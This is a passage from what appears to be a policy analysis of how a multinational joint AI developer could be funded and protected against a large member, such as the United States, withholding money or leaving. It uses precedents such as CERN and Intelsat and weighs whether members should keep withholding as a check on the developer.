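The members with the best alternatives have the least need to accept safeguards. The United States could agree that members who leave lose access, since that would barely affect it, but reject a large deposit or exit penalty that would deter it from leaving. The project would then be much better protected against Canada than against the United States, the member most able to damage it.

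The survival of other organizations is weak evidence that a joint AI developer could withstand a large contributor's threat. UNESCO and WHO survived American withdrawals by cutting back their work, and the UN in effect borrowed from its members by paying them late. An AI developer could also cut work and delay payments for a while, but its competitors would keep growing. OpenAI's computing capacity tripled in 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. A rival growing at that pace would be more than four times as large by the end of a 17-month dispute.

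This argument is very strong against a project that depends on American money, chips and sites, but weaker against one that never had them. It also assumes that the United States wants the concession more than it wants the project. At Intelsat, the United States could have built the network alone, but it kept its partners and later accepted a smaller share of the votes.

### The case that it could

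A joint developer only needs to hold out long enough that the contributor would rather settle. Several moderate safeguards could together make this possible, even if none could alone.

In the earlier example of a $100 billion developer, no member pays more than 22%, and the five equal hosts have spare capacity. If the largest member stopped paying and closed its site, the other four sites could carry all the work. The $25 billion reserve would cover the missing contribution for more than a year without any cuts, and the remaining members could then close the gap by paying 28% more. Income from customers would reduce that increase. If the largest member could foresee that it would lose its access and its deposit and cause only a manageable inconvenience, it might never make the threat.

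CERN refused Spain's demand when Spain's share was a little over 4%. The founders of an AI developer could in principle keep each member's share fairly small too, but finding enough rich members would be difficult. At least five countries would have to contribute about $20 billion a year each, whereas the European laboratory launched in December 2026 has about €1 billion altogether. The plan also does little to protect the developer's supply of chips, because it would still need them from the United States and Taiwan however many sites it had in Europe. A stockpile would delay the effects of a cutoff, but chips lose their value within a few years.

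### The case for keeping the power to withhold

Some people may not want a joint AI developer to be able to resist its members. Suppose it had its own income and computers, a large reserve, heavy penalties for leaving, and a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Its members could still vote, but a majority could abuse that power, and managers could mislead the members about what the AI could do. Withholding money is one of the few checks that would still work if voting failed. It requires no technical knowledge or force, and a government can reverse it.

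Forethought lists concentration and abuse of power among the main drawbacks of a joint project compared with regulated private companies. It favors a coalition of democracies partly because each member would fear being dominated by the others and insist on checks. The right to leave can act as such a check even when nobody uses it, which is why Daßler and colleagues warn against assuming that an unused exit clause has no effect.

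This check, however, belongs mainly to rich countries. The United States could withhold its money to stop a dangerous project, but it could do the same to demand a cheaper contract or a weaker safety rule. New Zealand's contribution would be too small for it to do either. The check would also weaken as the developer succeeded, because a company that earned its whole budget from customers would no longer need its members' money. That might also be when the developer was most powerful and most needed restraining.

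The founders could deal with part of this by letting members withhold money only as a group. Under CERN's double-majority rule, members that together pay more than 30% of the budget can block it. An AI developer could let a similar group freeze the money for its next large training run, while treating a single member's refusal to pay as a breach. If no member paid more than 22%, the largest contributor would need at least one ally to freeze the money. But under Forethought's division of the equity, the United States could do so alone.
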